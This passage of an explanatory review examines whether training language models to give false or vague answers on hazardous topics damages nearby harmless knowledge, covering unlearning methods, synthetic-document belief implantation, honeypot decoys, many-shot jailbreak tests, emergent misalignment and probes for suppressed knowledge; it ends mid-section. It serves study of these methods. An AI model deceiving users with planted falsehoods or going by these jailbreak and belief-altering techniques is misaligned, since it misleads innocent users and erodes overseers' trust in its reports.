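# Does training a model to give wrong answers on restricted topics damage what it knows nearby?

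## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this from enormous collections of writing, which include some material that developers would prefer nobody could retrieve, such as instructions for making weapons. Developers usually train the model to refuse requests for this material. Under some safety proposals, they would instead train it to give a substitute answer, which is either vague or false but plausible. The questions that developers do not want answered correctly form the restricted topic. A model stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, so training that changes its answers on one topic may also change its answers on others.

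Suppose a developer writes a thousand questions about a dangerous toxin, pairs each with a confident wrong answer, and trains a chat model on the pairs. Later a medical student asks the model how doctors treat poisoning by a related toxin, one that acts on the body in a similar way and appears in the same textbook chapters. The student's question is harmless and the developer never put it in the training data, but the model may still answer it wrongly.

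The treatment of the related toxin is an example of neighbouring knowledge, meaning harmless facts that share entities, concepts or wording with the restricted topic. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) start from the worry that unlearning, which is training meant to remove or suppress chosen knowledge, could make a model lose flu, vaccines and basic immunology along with anthrax. They used a search system to rank Wikipedia articles by closeness to a topic. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the third-ranked article is about the bacterium itself, which any microbiology student needs to know about. For Agent Orange, the herbicide, the list includes an album of the same name and the blood orange. These are related to the herbicide only by wording, but that matters because a model learns from text, and training can disturb two things merely because they often appear together.

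### Three harms that need three tests

The student could get a wrong answer because the knowledge is lost, meaning that training has overwritten the fact about treatment and no rephrasing of the question will bring it back. The knowledge could instead be suppressed, meaning that the model still has the fact but its habit of answering toxin questions wrongly has carried over to this one. Training could also have caused wider dishonesty, making the model more willing to deceive in general. The student might see no sign of this, but it might appear when someone else asks about an unrelated subject, such as a contract.

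*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines terms that help separate these. A model's belief is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, when nothing in the prompt offers a reason to lie. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and is meant to make the receiver accept a falsehood. In these terms, lost knowledge is a change in belief, suppressed knowledge is a change in the statement but not the belief, and wider dishonesty is a higher rate of lying across subjects. Among the 27 models compared in the paper, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so a good score on facts is not evidence of honesty.

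Their way of finding a model's belief is unreliable for the toxin, though, because a model trained to give false answers will also give them to neutral questions. The procedure would then record the falsehood as the belief. To tell lost knowledge from suppressed knowledge, a tester has to look beyond the model's plain reply for the true fact.

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though they have stored the right one. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while still assigning a high probability to Olympia. A chemistry question in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) is closer to the toxin case. A model picked the correct option in 12 of 15 samples when asked the question plainly, but picked a particular wrong option in 4 of 5 when the question followed a sentence announcing a harmful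 purpose. The samples are few, but the model clearly still had the fact.

Tests of knowledge can miss dishonesty. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model to each assert one false claim, such as that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union. They tested general knowledge in the copies trained on two of these claims, and scores stayed within about one point of the original model's. But the training also made the model give more harmful or dishonest answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

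### How training pushes a model towards an answer

Developers first train a model on a vast body of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of examples, each consisting of a prompt x and a target reply y. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the aim as making the target reply as probable as possible, token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Put as a quantity to reduce, this is the training loss. For one example:

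loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here P is the probability the model gives each token of the target, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower the total over all examples.

Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.90 and some false word 0.01. If the target is the correct word, the loss on that token is −ln 0.90, about 0.11, and the model has little left to learn. If the target is the false word, the loss is −ln 0.01, about 4.6. The probabilities of all possible next words must sum to one, so raising the false word's probability lowers the others. The correct word's probability can fall the furthest, and the push to lower it is strongest where the model was most confident in the correct word.

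The formula does not measure whether an answer is true. It also leaves out the medical student's question, because the sum covers only the examples in the training set. The effect on what the model knows about the related toxin depends on how much that topic and the restricted one rely on the same weights. Developers can bring some neighbouring topics into the sum by adding retain data, meaning correct examples that protect knowledge worth keeping, but they cannot include every neighbouring topic.

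Much of the research on false answers uses a cheap form of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a large table of weights, W₀. Full fine-tuning may change every entry. Hu and colleagues freeze W₀ and train two thin tables, B and A, whose product adds a correction:

output = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. A table with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns has about 151 million weights, while a rank-2 correction (B two columns wide, A two rows deep) has only about 49,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough for a table of that size.

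LoRA keeps the original weights frozen and adds a correction, BA, so anyone who has the correction can subtract it and recover the original model. But the student is using the model with the correction applied, and BA multiplies every input that passes through the layer, including those from questions about the related toxin. LoRA restricts the mathematical form of the change but doesn't limit which topics it affects.

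### Looking for what survived

A standard way to check for damage is to test the model on a multiple-choice benchmark. The best known is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability.

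MMLU is not sensitive enough for the student's problem. Its test portion has 14,079 questions, with as few as 100 in a subject. If training cut a model's correct answers in one such subject from 90 to the 25 expected from guessing, the share of correct answers across the whole test would drop by less than half a percentage point. Rinberg and colleagues object that unlearning studies typically score the targeted questions and a generic benchmark such as MMLU, but not the topics in between, which is where the related toxin falls.

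The test format also matters, because choosing a letter is a different task from writing an answer. After Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong answers, the models wrote wrong answers to new questions of the same kind, but still assigned higher probabilities to the true answers in multiple-choice tests. A model can therefore do well on a multiple-choice benchmark while giving users false written answers. A gap between the two formats is a clue that the model is suppressing knowledge.

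Linear probes examine a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), is a simple classifier fitted to those lists. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built a truth probe from 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, using activations from one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. They then applied it to facts they had tried to overwrite, scoring the true and false versions separately. In the toxin case, a tester would score a correct and an incorrect statement about treating the related toxin. If the correct statement still scored higher even though the model wrote the incorrect one, that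 would suggest suppression.

Probes can find knowledge that a model's answers don't show, even when nobody has trained the model to be wrong. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three models, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and measured how reliably different scoring methods ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. A linear classifier reading the models' activations found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method based on output probabilities, with 57% more for one model and 14% more for another. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Finding hidden knowledge in a model trained on false answers is therefore little evidence that the training hid it, unless the gap between what probes find and what the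 model writes is larger than it was before the training.

It is also somewhat uncertain what a truth probe measures. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), it may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent an implanted claim differently for reasons unrelated to disbelief, such as odd vocabulary in the training documents. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to output signals only slightly improved detection of a model's mistakes. The improvement on multiple-choice questions was 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe's result is stronger evidence when the multiple-choice probabilities agree with it.

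### False answers as label noise

Label noise means training examples whose target answer is wrong. The term comes from classification, where a label might say that a photograph shows a dog. Labels can be wrong because hired annotators get tired, because the task is hard even for experts, or because an attacker changes them. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Large networks have enough weights to fit such a dataset whatever the share of wrong labels, and they then do worse on examples they have not seen.

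A network can fit a bad label by memorizing it, which means learning the individual example without learning a rule that covers new ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorization score as the probability that the network gives an example's label when trained with that example, minus the probability that it does so when trained without it. If a network gives a certain wrong answer 95% of the time after seeing it in training and 2% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.93, and the network has memorized the answer. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) points out that memorizing a label is the only way to fit it when the rest of the data gives no clue to it.

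If the model memorized each false answer as an isolated exception, it might still give the medical student correct answers about the related toxin. But Feldman also expects a network's prediction on one example to be correlated with its predictions on others of the same type, so even a memorized exception can affect answers to related questions.

A deliberately false answer fits the definition of label noise reasonably well. It affects the loss exactly as an annotator's mistake would, and the definition already includes labels flipped on purpose. A vague substitute answer fits less well, because it withholds the truth without contradicting it. Results on label noise can therefore be used to predict the effects of training on false answers, but the comparison is imperfect in several ways.

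The developer chooses the errors and can make a thousand false answers fit one consistent account, which a network can learn. Annotators' accidental mistakes rarely fit together this way.

The errors also cover the whole topic. A thousand false answers among 100,000 training examples make an overall noise rate of 1%, but the rate on the toxin itself is 100%. Feldman notes that when a mislabelled example sits among many similar ones, the network can infer the right label from the others, but here the others are wrong too. If the false answers are consistent, removing one would hardly change the model's reply to that question, because the remaining 999 teach the same thing. The memorization score would therefore be close to zero. By this definition, the model would have learned a general rule rather than memorized the answers, and whether the student gets a correct answer depends on how broadly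 that rule applies.

What the model knew beforehand also matters. Classic experiments on label noise start with an untrained network, which has no earlier answer to contradict. Feldman's argument for fitting odd labels likewise assumes that the label in the data is the one most likely to be correct, given all the evidence the learner has. The opposite is true for a model that already knows about the toxin, because it is trained to give an answer it had good reason to rate as improbable. The model may lose the old fact, or keep it and write something else, and theories of label noise do not predict which.

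## How safety training produces substitute and false answers

Refusal training pairs a hazardous question with a reply such as "I can't help with that." A developer who wants a substitute answer has to replace that refusal with another reply. The choice of reply affects what the medical student would read if the training spread to the related toxin, and how strongly the training conflicts with facts the model has already learned.

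In 2023 and 2024 researchers tried training models to replace unwanted answers with unrelated text, text that a model ignorant of the topic might write, or invented answers that fit the question. They usually wanted to remove harmful replies or copyrighted and private material, and false answers were often a by-product. By 2025 some researchers were producing false answers on purpose, either by training a model on thousands of fabricated documents or by having a second model write the answers.

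### Unrelated and generic text

Yao, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, began with harmful questions and the harmful answers they wanted a model to stop giving. They trained the model to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

ε₁ · L_forget + ε₂ · L_random + ε₃ · L_normal

L_forget is the ordinary training loss on the harmful answer with its sign reversed, so reducing it makes that answer less probable. Researchers call this gradient ascent. L_random is the ordinary loss on replies taken from unrelated questions. L_normal measures how much the model's token probabilities on harmless questions differ from the original model's. It serves the same purpose as retain data, but it keeps the model close to the original's answers whether or not they were right.

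The borrowed replies are about as close to random errors as training can get, since the model sees many of them for the same question and they don't form a consistent false account. The three models tested, the largest with seven billion parameters, almost stopped giving harmful answers to the trained questions and mostly wrote blank space or nonsense instead. Yao and colleagues also wanted the effect to reach similar questions outside the training set. That makes sense for harmful requests, but it makes neighbouring knowledge harder to protect. The training has to affect other toxin questions without affecting the student's question, and only L_normal limits its spread.

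Reversing the loss can damage ordinary language too. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a Llama 2 model. Their example is a character who says "Hello. My name is Harry." Penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" there would mostly damage its ability to use the words "my name is". They instead estimated what a model not trained on the books would predict, and trained on those predictions.

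They estimated this in two ways. For the first, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and looked for words whose scores rose, since those words are probably specific to the story. They then subtracted a multiple of the rise:

generic score = original score − α · max(0, reinforced score − original score)

Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 8 and "her" at 5 as the next word, and the further-trained copy scores them at 9 and 4.5. The score for "Ron" rose by 1, so it is lowered to 8 − 5 × 1 = 3. The score for "her" did not rise, so it stays at 5, and "her" becomes the training target.

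For the second estimate, Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to build a dictionary that paired about 1,500 distinctive expressions with ordinary replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They swapped in the replacements, recorded what the original model predicted for the altered text, and applied the subtraction to those predictions. They then trained the model to produce the resulting words when given the unaltered books.

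After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero. The model's score on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, fell from 0.577 to 0.557. Asked who Harry Potter is, the trained model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. That claim was not in the training data. Each training target was a bland next word, and the model combined such words into a confident false biography. A developer who aims for vague answers may therefore get false ones without having chosen or seen them.

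Eldan and Russinovich warned that their method might remove more than the books, such as what the model had learned from Wikipedia's article about them. They assumed that further training on related text would restore it. They were also unsure how well the method would work on textbooks, which have fewer unique terms like "Quidditch". In toxicology, for example, "dose", "receptor" and "antidote" appear in the chapter on every toxin, so training that detaches them from one toxin could weaken their links to others.

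### Plausible alternatives

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues argued in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) that a model trained to forget facts will drift into gibberish if it has no guidance on what to write instead. Training it to reply "I don't know" requires larger changes to the weights, because that reply is so unlike the model's original answers, and these changes may harm the model's writing.

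Their solution was to have the model write its own falsehoods. They gave it a question and the true answer, told it to change the facts while keeping the reply plausible, and sampled five alternatives. They then trained the model to prefer the alternatives to the truth, using a variant of direct preference optimization, a standard method for teaching a model to favour one reply over another. For a question x with true answer t and alternative a, the loss is:

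loss = −(2/β) · log σ( β · log[P_new(a | x) / P_old(a | x)] − β · log[P_new(t | x) / P_old(t | x)] ) + w · L_retain

P_old is a reply's probability before this training and P_new is its probability now, so each ratio measures how much this training has changed that probability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change, and L_retain is the ordinary loss on retain data, weighted by w.

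At the start both ratios equal 1, so their logarithms equal 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the first term with β = 1 is −2 ln 0.5, or about 1.39. Suppose training doubles the probability of the alternative and halves that of the truth. The difference between the logarithms is then about 1.39, σ of that is 0.8, and the term falls to 0.45. As the difference grows, the term approaches zero and has less effect on the model. The loss in gradient ascent has no lower limit, so training keeps reducing the probability of the true answer, which helps explain why it often ruins the model's writing.

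Mekala and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. A Llama 2 model had learned these facts through fine-tuning, and the task was to make it forget some of the authors. The method succeeded if a statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned about those authors, which by convention requires a p-value above 0.05. When 10% of the authors were to be forgotten, the p-value was 0.74. General usefulness, measured separately, stayed at 0.62. A judge model rated 86% of the answers about the forgotten authors as sensible and consistent with the question, compared with 65% for "I don't know" training and 20% for a method that only made the true answers less likely.

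For the toxin, the most telling result comes from a version of the experiment that left out the part of the loss that lowers the probability of the true answer. The p-value fell to 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Training on the alternatives with the ordinary fine-tuning loss did no better, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. A developer who trains a model on toxin questions paired with wrong answers is using essentially this second procedure. The models had learned to write falsehoods, but the probabilities they gave to true and false answers still showed that they had once learned the truth. The models had also learned the facts in a short fine-tuning run, and knowledge from the original training on vast amounts of text may be harder to remove.

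The model answered less confidently when each question had more alternatives. The average probability it gave its own replies about the removed authors was 0.87 with one alternative per question, 0.78 with five, and 0.65 with ten. Mekala and colleagues wanted low confidence because they worried about misinformation and hoped that other software could filter out uncertain answers. A developer trying to fool a misuser would want high confidence, so that the model gives the same decoy each time. If five conflicting recipes are all likely, anyone who asks several times will notice that they disagree.

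### Fabricated documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning produces that consistency. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) developed the procedure largely at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and describe it in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. The developer first writes a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, and extracts key facts from it. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, generates specific ideas for each kind, and writes several documents per idea. The model then revises the documents to make them more realistic and consistent with the description. Most of the experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku used 40,000 training documents.

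Fine-tuning treats these documents like pretraining text. It applies the ordinary loss to articles and reports instead of replies to questions, and it does not directly penalize the true answer. The model has to learn the claim from the documents and then apply it in conversation. Because every document comes from one description, the errors are consistent and can support new conclusions. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, Haiku used that law to solve physics problems. But when the prompt described both that law and the true inverse square law and asked which was more likely, Haiku recognized the true one.

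Wang and colleagues then applied the method to restricted topics. They trained Haiku on false accounts of how to make ricin, methamphetamine and a Molotov cocktail, and of how to break into a high-security biological laboratory. When asked directly, the model still refused. The researchers then tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusal training. Theirs placed 400 examples of compliance before the request. The original model gave accurate information, while the retrained one almost always gave the false version, such as a Molotov cocktail made of orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint.

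A misuser therefore sees the false answers only after getting past the model's refusals. But the model has no reason to refuse the medical student's harmless question about treatment, so if the false account has spread to the related toxin, the student will receive it on the first try.

Wang and colleagues tested for such damage with MMLU's college chemistry questions and found no drop in scores for models trained on false accounts of ricin and methamphetamine. That rules out a general loss of chemistry knowledge, but not damage to the topics closest to either substance. They list reliability on "adjacent but benign topics" as an open question, though preliminary results suggest no harm. The retrained models were slightly less safe. Their score on HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and an automated attack that had failed against the original model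 succeeded against them, although they still gave only false information.

Researchers have since come to use the technique regularly. Slocum and colleagues found that it often, but not always, implants claims that hold up under challenge. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* describes adjustments to their procedure that other researchers can use.

### Decoys from a separate model

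A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and have a separate model write the decoy. In computer security, a honeypot is a fake target that attracts intruders and exposes their methods. Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) built one for chat models in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*. They fine-tuned a small bait model on user prompts paired with follow-up questions that probe for dangerous intent. When someone writes to the protected model, a filter removes any usable dangerous detail from its reply, and the bait model adds a vague but tempting question. A person with bad intentions may reveal more in response.

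The system defended successfully against 98% of a set of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared with 20% for GPT-4o's built-in defences. Every conversation in the set was an attack, so a system that treated all users as attackers would have scored 100%. The rate of false alarms is unknown and could be high, because the system's thirteen sensitive categories include health consultation, which would cover the medical student's question.

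*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses written instructions, rather than training, to assign four roles to language-model agents. One agent stalls with ambiguous replies, another offers advice that looks useful but leads nowhere, a third checks the conversation for signs of attack, and the fourth coordinates the rest. All four are instructed to answer harmless questions directly. Across four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the system cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 69% relative to other defences. Li and colleagues also assembled 100 harmless conversations to match their 100 attacks, which makes it possible to measure false alarms. The distinction can be fine, since a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse counts as harmless, while a request for an article asserting that a president is an addict is the final step of an attack.

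Neither system can overwrite the protected model's knowledge, because neither changes its weights. The student could still receive a misleading reply if the system misclassified the question as an attack, but a developer could correct that by adjusting the filter or the instructions. Because the protection sits outside the model, anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the decoys. This approach therefore does little for models with published weights.

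### Why a developer might prefer falsehood to refusal

A refusal shows an attacker that the attempt has failed, so they can rephrase the request and try again. Wu and colleagues blame this feedback for the success of multi-turn jailbreaks, in which attackers adjust their approach after each reply. A plausible false recipe gives no such signal, so the attacker may stop asking and buy the wrong materials. They may discover the problem only when the recipe fails, and may never learn why it failed.

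How long the deception lasts depends on how easily the misuser can check the answer. Wang and colleagues ask whether people could compare the model's replies with other sources, and whether a model that can use outside tools would still help them. Almost nobody would believe instructions for making a firebomb from orange juice. A wrong temperature in the middle of a long laboratory procedure might fool even a trained chemist, but such an answer has to be technically sophisticated, and it will share more vocabulary and reasoning with legitimate chemistry.

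The other argument for training a model to give false answers is that they might replace the knowledge itself. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold an answer but does little to remove the knowledge behind it, which is why a successful jailbreak can recover accurate instructions. Even partly replacing that knowledge could help. If the model contains both a true and a false account, and nothing in its weights marks which is true, an attacker who gets past the refusals has gained little.

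The evidence for such replacement is mixed. The jailbreak results of Wang and colleagues support it, since the model usually gave the false account even under pressure. The TOFU results count against it, at least for training that only raises the probability of false answers. Wang and colleagues also point out that many unlearning methods leave the true information in the weights, where a small amount of further fine-tuning can recover it. They suggest a stricter test, in which researchers try to train the model to tell its true beliefs from the inserted ones. If the model can learn to do this, the falsehood hid the knowledge rather than replacing it.

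Developers face a trade-off between preventing misuse and protecting neighbouring knowledge. Training a model to hide the truth behind a false answer leaves the hazardous knowledge recoverable, but probably also leaves knowledge of how to treat the related toxin recoverable. Thoroughly replacing the hazardous knowledge would protect better against misuse, but would have to alter more of whatever the two topics share.

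### What a false answer costs

A refusal is also informative to an honest user. A medical student who is refused knows to open a textbook or ask a supervisor, but one who receives a fluent wrong answer has no reason to look further and may act on it. When Yao and colleagues compared their method with that of Eldan and Russinovich, they argued that a meaningless answer, even a string of nonsense, is better than an incorrect one.

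False answers could mislead many innocent people, because most people who ask about dangerous subjects mean no harm. Suppose 100,000 people ask about toxins and 100 of them are planning a poisoning. If a filter catches 99% of the poisoners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, the model will give false answers to 99 poisoners and 999 innocent people. If the model refused to answer instead, those 999 people would be annoyed but not deceived.

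False answers also conflict with developers' published standards. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. A passage reproduced in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to decline a task without giving reasons if it is open about not helping, like "a transparent conscientious objector". The same passage rejects deliberately poor answers presented as Claude's best effort, and a fake recipe offered as a real one fits that description closely. Anthropic reasons, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that people will increasingly need to trust what AI systems say about themselves and the world.

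By Ren and colleagues' definition of lying, a model that has fully absorbed a false account of ricin from synthetic documents is only mistaken when it repeats the account, and the developer is responsible for the deception. This may affect whether the model learns to be dishonest elsewhere, but the user is misled either way, and the constitution's concern for public trust applies equally.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published standard, the Model Spec, as its formal framework for model behaviour and a response to the need for clear public frameworks. A public framework is useful only if it describes what the models do, and unannounced false answers would make it misleading on the topics where errors are most dangerous.

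Wang and colleagues warn that the technique could also damage models' trust in people. Models that expect people to routinely alter their beliefs may stop believing what people tell them, which would be a problem if developers one day need a model to believe something true and important. The researchers add that current models, when asked, often express discomfort at the idea of being taught false information, though whether that deserves moral weight is an open question. They encourage caution about using the technique outside research. If a developer applies it to a widely used model, they recommend telling both the model and the public, without necessarily revealing which facts are false. People trying to misuse the model would then know to check its answers, but they would still not know which ones to distrust.

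None of the works discussed here documents a publicly deployed model whose developer trained it to give false answers on hazardous topics. Wang and colleagues describe their demonstrations as simplified proofs of concept that are not ready for deployment.

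## Random errors, consistent errors and what a network learns from each

A network trained on random errors can only memorize the individual answers, but one trained on consistent errors can learn a false rule and apply it to new questions, perhaps including the medical student's. Researchers have studied this difference mainly in networks trained from scratch to label pictures or do sums, so their results are only indirect evidence of what might happen with the toxin.

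### Networks can fit pure noise

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network able to memorize random labels can still do well on new data when it is trained on true ones. The traditional view was that such a network would do badly. The researchers replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard image networks on it. One network learned all of the random labels but classified only 9.78% of new photographs correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again fitted every training example and classified 85.75% of new photographs correctly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

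*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the network's training score is near perfect in both cases, although it has learned something general in only one of them. Similarly, a developer whose model reproduces all thousand false answers about a toxin can't tell from this whether the model memorized the answers or learned a rule. The developer can find out only by asking it new questions.

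Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the labels randomized. The networks still fitted every training label, but their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. They had learned what they could from the correct labels and memorized the random ones.

Networks trained on partly random labels learned simple, widely shared patterns first and the exceptions later. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy on correctly labelled images held back from training. That accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted their training data, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little harm to learning from real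 ones.

Engineers often respond to label noise by stopping training early, before the network memorizes the errors. A developer who wants a model to give false answers must instead keep training until the model has learned them. In these experiments, accuracy on everything else declined at that stage.

Random errors can do little harm if enough correct examples remain. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all the correct examples and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognized 91% of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection. Random errors push the weights in conflicting directions that roughly cancel, which leaves a small but steady push from the correct labels. Because this push is weaker, the network needs more correct examples. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed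 about 2,000 when random labels outnumbered correct ones by ten to one, and about 10,000 at fifty to one.

Rolnick and colleagues also varied which images carried the random labels. When the mislabelled images came from a similar collection with different classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell about half as much as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself. Random labels on static did no harm. So the errors did most damage to how well the network recognised images like the mislabelled ones. This is reassuring about a model's knowledge of distant subjects such as tax law, but less so about its knowledge of the related toxin.

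### Why memorizing odd cases can help

Feldman argues that memorization is often necessary, because real data contain many kinds of example that appear only once. A network cannot distinguish a one-off mistake from the only example of a rare but genuine type, so if it ignored everything unusual, it would also miss the genuine types. In one worked example, there are 50,000 kinds of item. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 items, about 17% are the only one of their kind, and a network that failed to fit them would lose about seven percentage points of accuracy.

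*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* supports the argument with experiments on ImageNet. About 32% of the training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. Recognition of 1,462 test images depended noticeably on memorized training images. For 1,298 of these, it depended on just one training image, which in most cases looked like the test image.

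This fits Feldman's expectation that a memorized example affects predictions on similar ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of features. This is useful when the memorized answer is correct, but the same process could carry a false answer to a near-identical question. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing errors may reduce performance when noise is heavy, and notes that it is unclear how far Feldman's theory applies to typical datasets.

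### How many errors it takes to displace the truth

Whether a network can see past its errors depends on how the errors are distributed. Consider a kind of question with K possible answers, of which one is correct. Let η be the share of training examples that give a wrong answer. If the errors spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers, the correct answer appears with frequency 1 − η and each wrong one with frequency η/(K − 1). The correct answer is the most common as long as

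1 − η > η/(K − 1), which simplifies to η < (K − 1)/K.

With ten possible answers, the limit is 0.9. At η = 0.85, 15% of the examples give the correct answer and about 9.4% give each wrong one. The MNIST experiment with 100 random labels per correct one came very close to the limit. About 10 of the 100 random labels were right by chance, so about 11 in every 101 labels were correct and η was about 0.89.

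If every error gives the same wrong answer, the truth has to outnumber that one alternative:

1 − η > η, which simplifies to η < 1/2.

When every error gives the same false answer, the true answer is the most common only while the error rate η is below one half, however many other answers are possible. At η = 0.6, 60% of the examples give the false answer and 40% give the true one. Random errors can make up most of the data without any single false answer outnumbering the true one, because they are spread across many alternatives.

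*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that when errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, networks meeting certain technical conditions approach the best possible accuracy at any noise rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, given unlimited data. In the paper's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise neared that limit. The paper also tested errors that always turned one class into the next, so that a mislabelled 3 was always labelled 4. Networks then tolerated noise up to about one half, which is the limit for errors of that kind. Rolnick and colleagues tested errors between these two extremes and found that unevenness did little extra harm until the most common false label was nearly as frequent as the true one.

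Language models that already have general knowledge show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted up to 40% of the target answers in three tasks. One task was to judge whether a review was positive or negative. Each review has only one possible wrong label, so the limit is one half. With 40% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of a model with half a billion parameters (weights) fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, and that of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 94.1% to 85.1%. In translation, where the errors were unrelated sentences, the larger model's score fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. But in a question-answering task, randomly chosen wrong answers lowered the smaller model's score from 68.0 to 49.7. Having many possible wrong answers evidently helps less in some tasks than in others.

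### Why a low overall error rate is no protection

Both limits apply to examples that the network treats as alike. In the earlier example of 1,000 false toxin answers among 100,000 training examples, the overall noise rate is 1%, far below both limits, but within the restricted topic η is 1, which exceeds any limit below 1. The 99,000 correct answers about other subjects do not supply the correct answers about the toxin. Priebe and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that every example has the same chance of being wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an older language model, coped with artificial random noise but did much worse when the chance of an error depended on the example, as it does when noise is confined to one subgroup.

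For the student's question, η could fall between 0 and 1. Suppose one antidote works for a whole family of toxins, and the model treats all questions about treating them as alike. The training data contain 300 such questions with false answers, plus 100 with the correct antidote as retain data, so η is 0.75. If the false answers are spread evenly over 100 wrong treatments, each wrong treatment appears three times and the correct one 100 times. If all 300 name the same wrong treatment, it appears three times as often as the correct one. Four correct examples would outnumber any single scattered error, but the developer would need 301 to outnumber the consistent one.

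This count leaves out what the model learned before fine-tuning, which may already favour the correct antidote. It also treats the questions as interchangeable, although a model might learn to tell toxins apart. Still, it shows that retain data can counter scattered errors much better than a single false account, and that without any correct examples the developer depends entirely on the model's earlier knowledge.

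### What survives under a memorized error

A model that memorizes a false answer may have lost the true one or only suppressed it. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small language models trained from scratch on two tasks where a clear rule determines the right answer.

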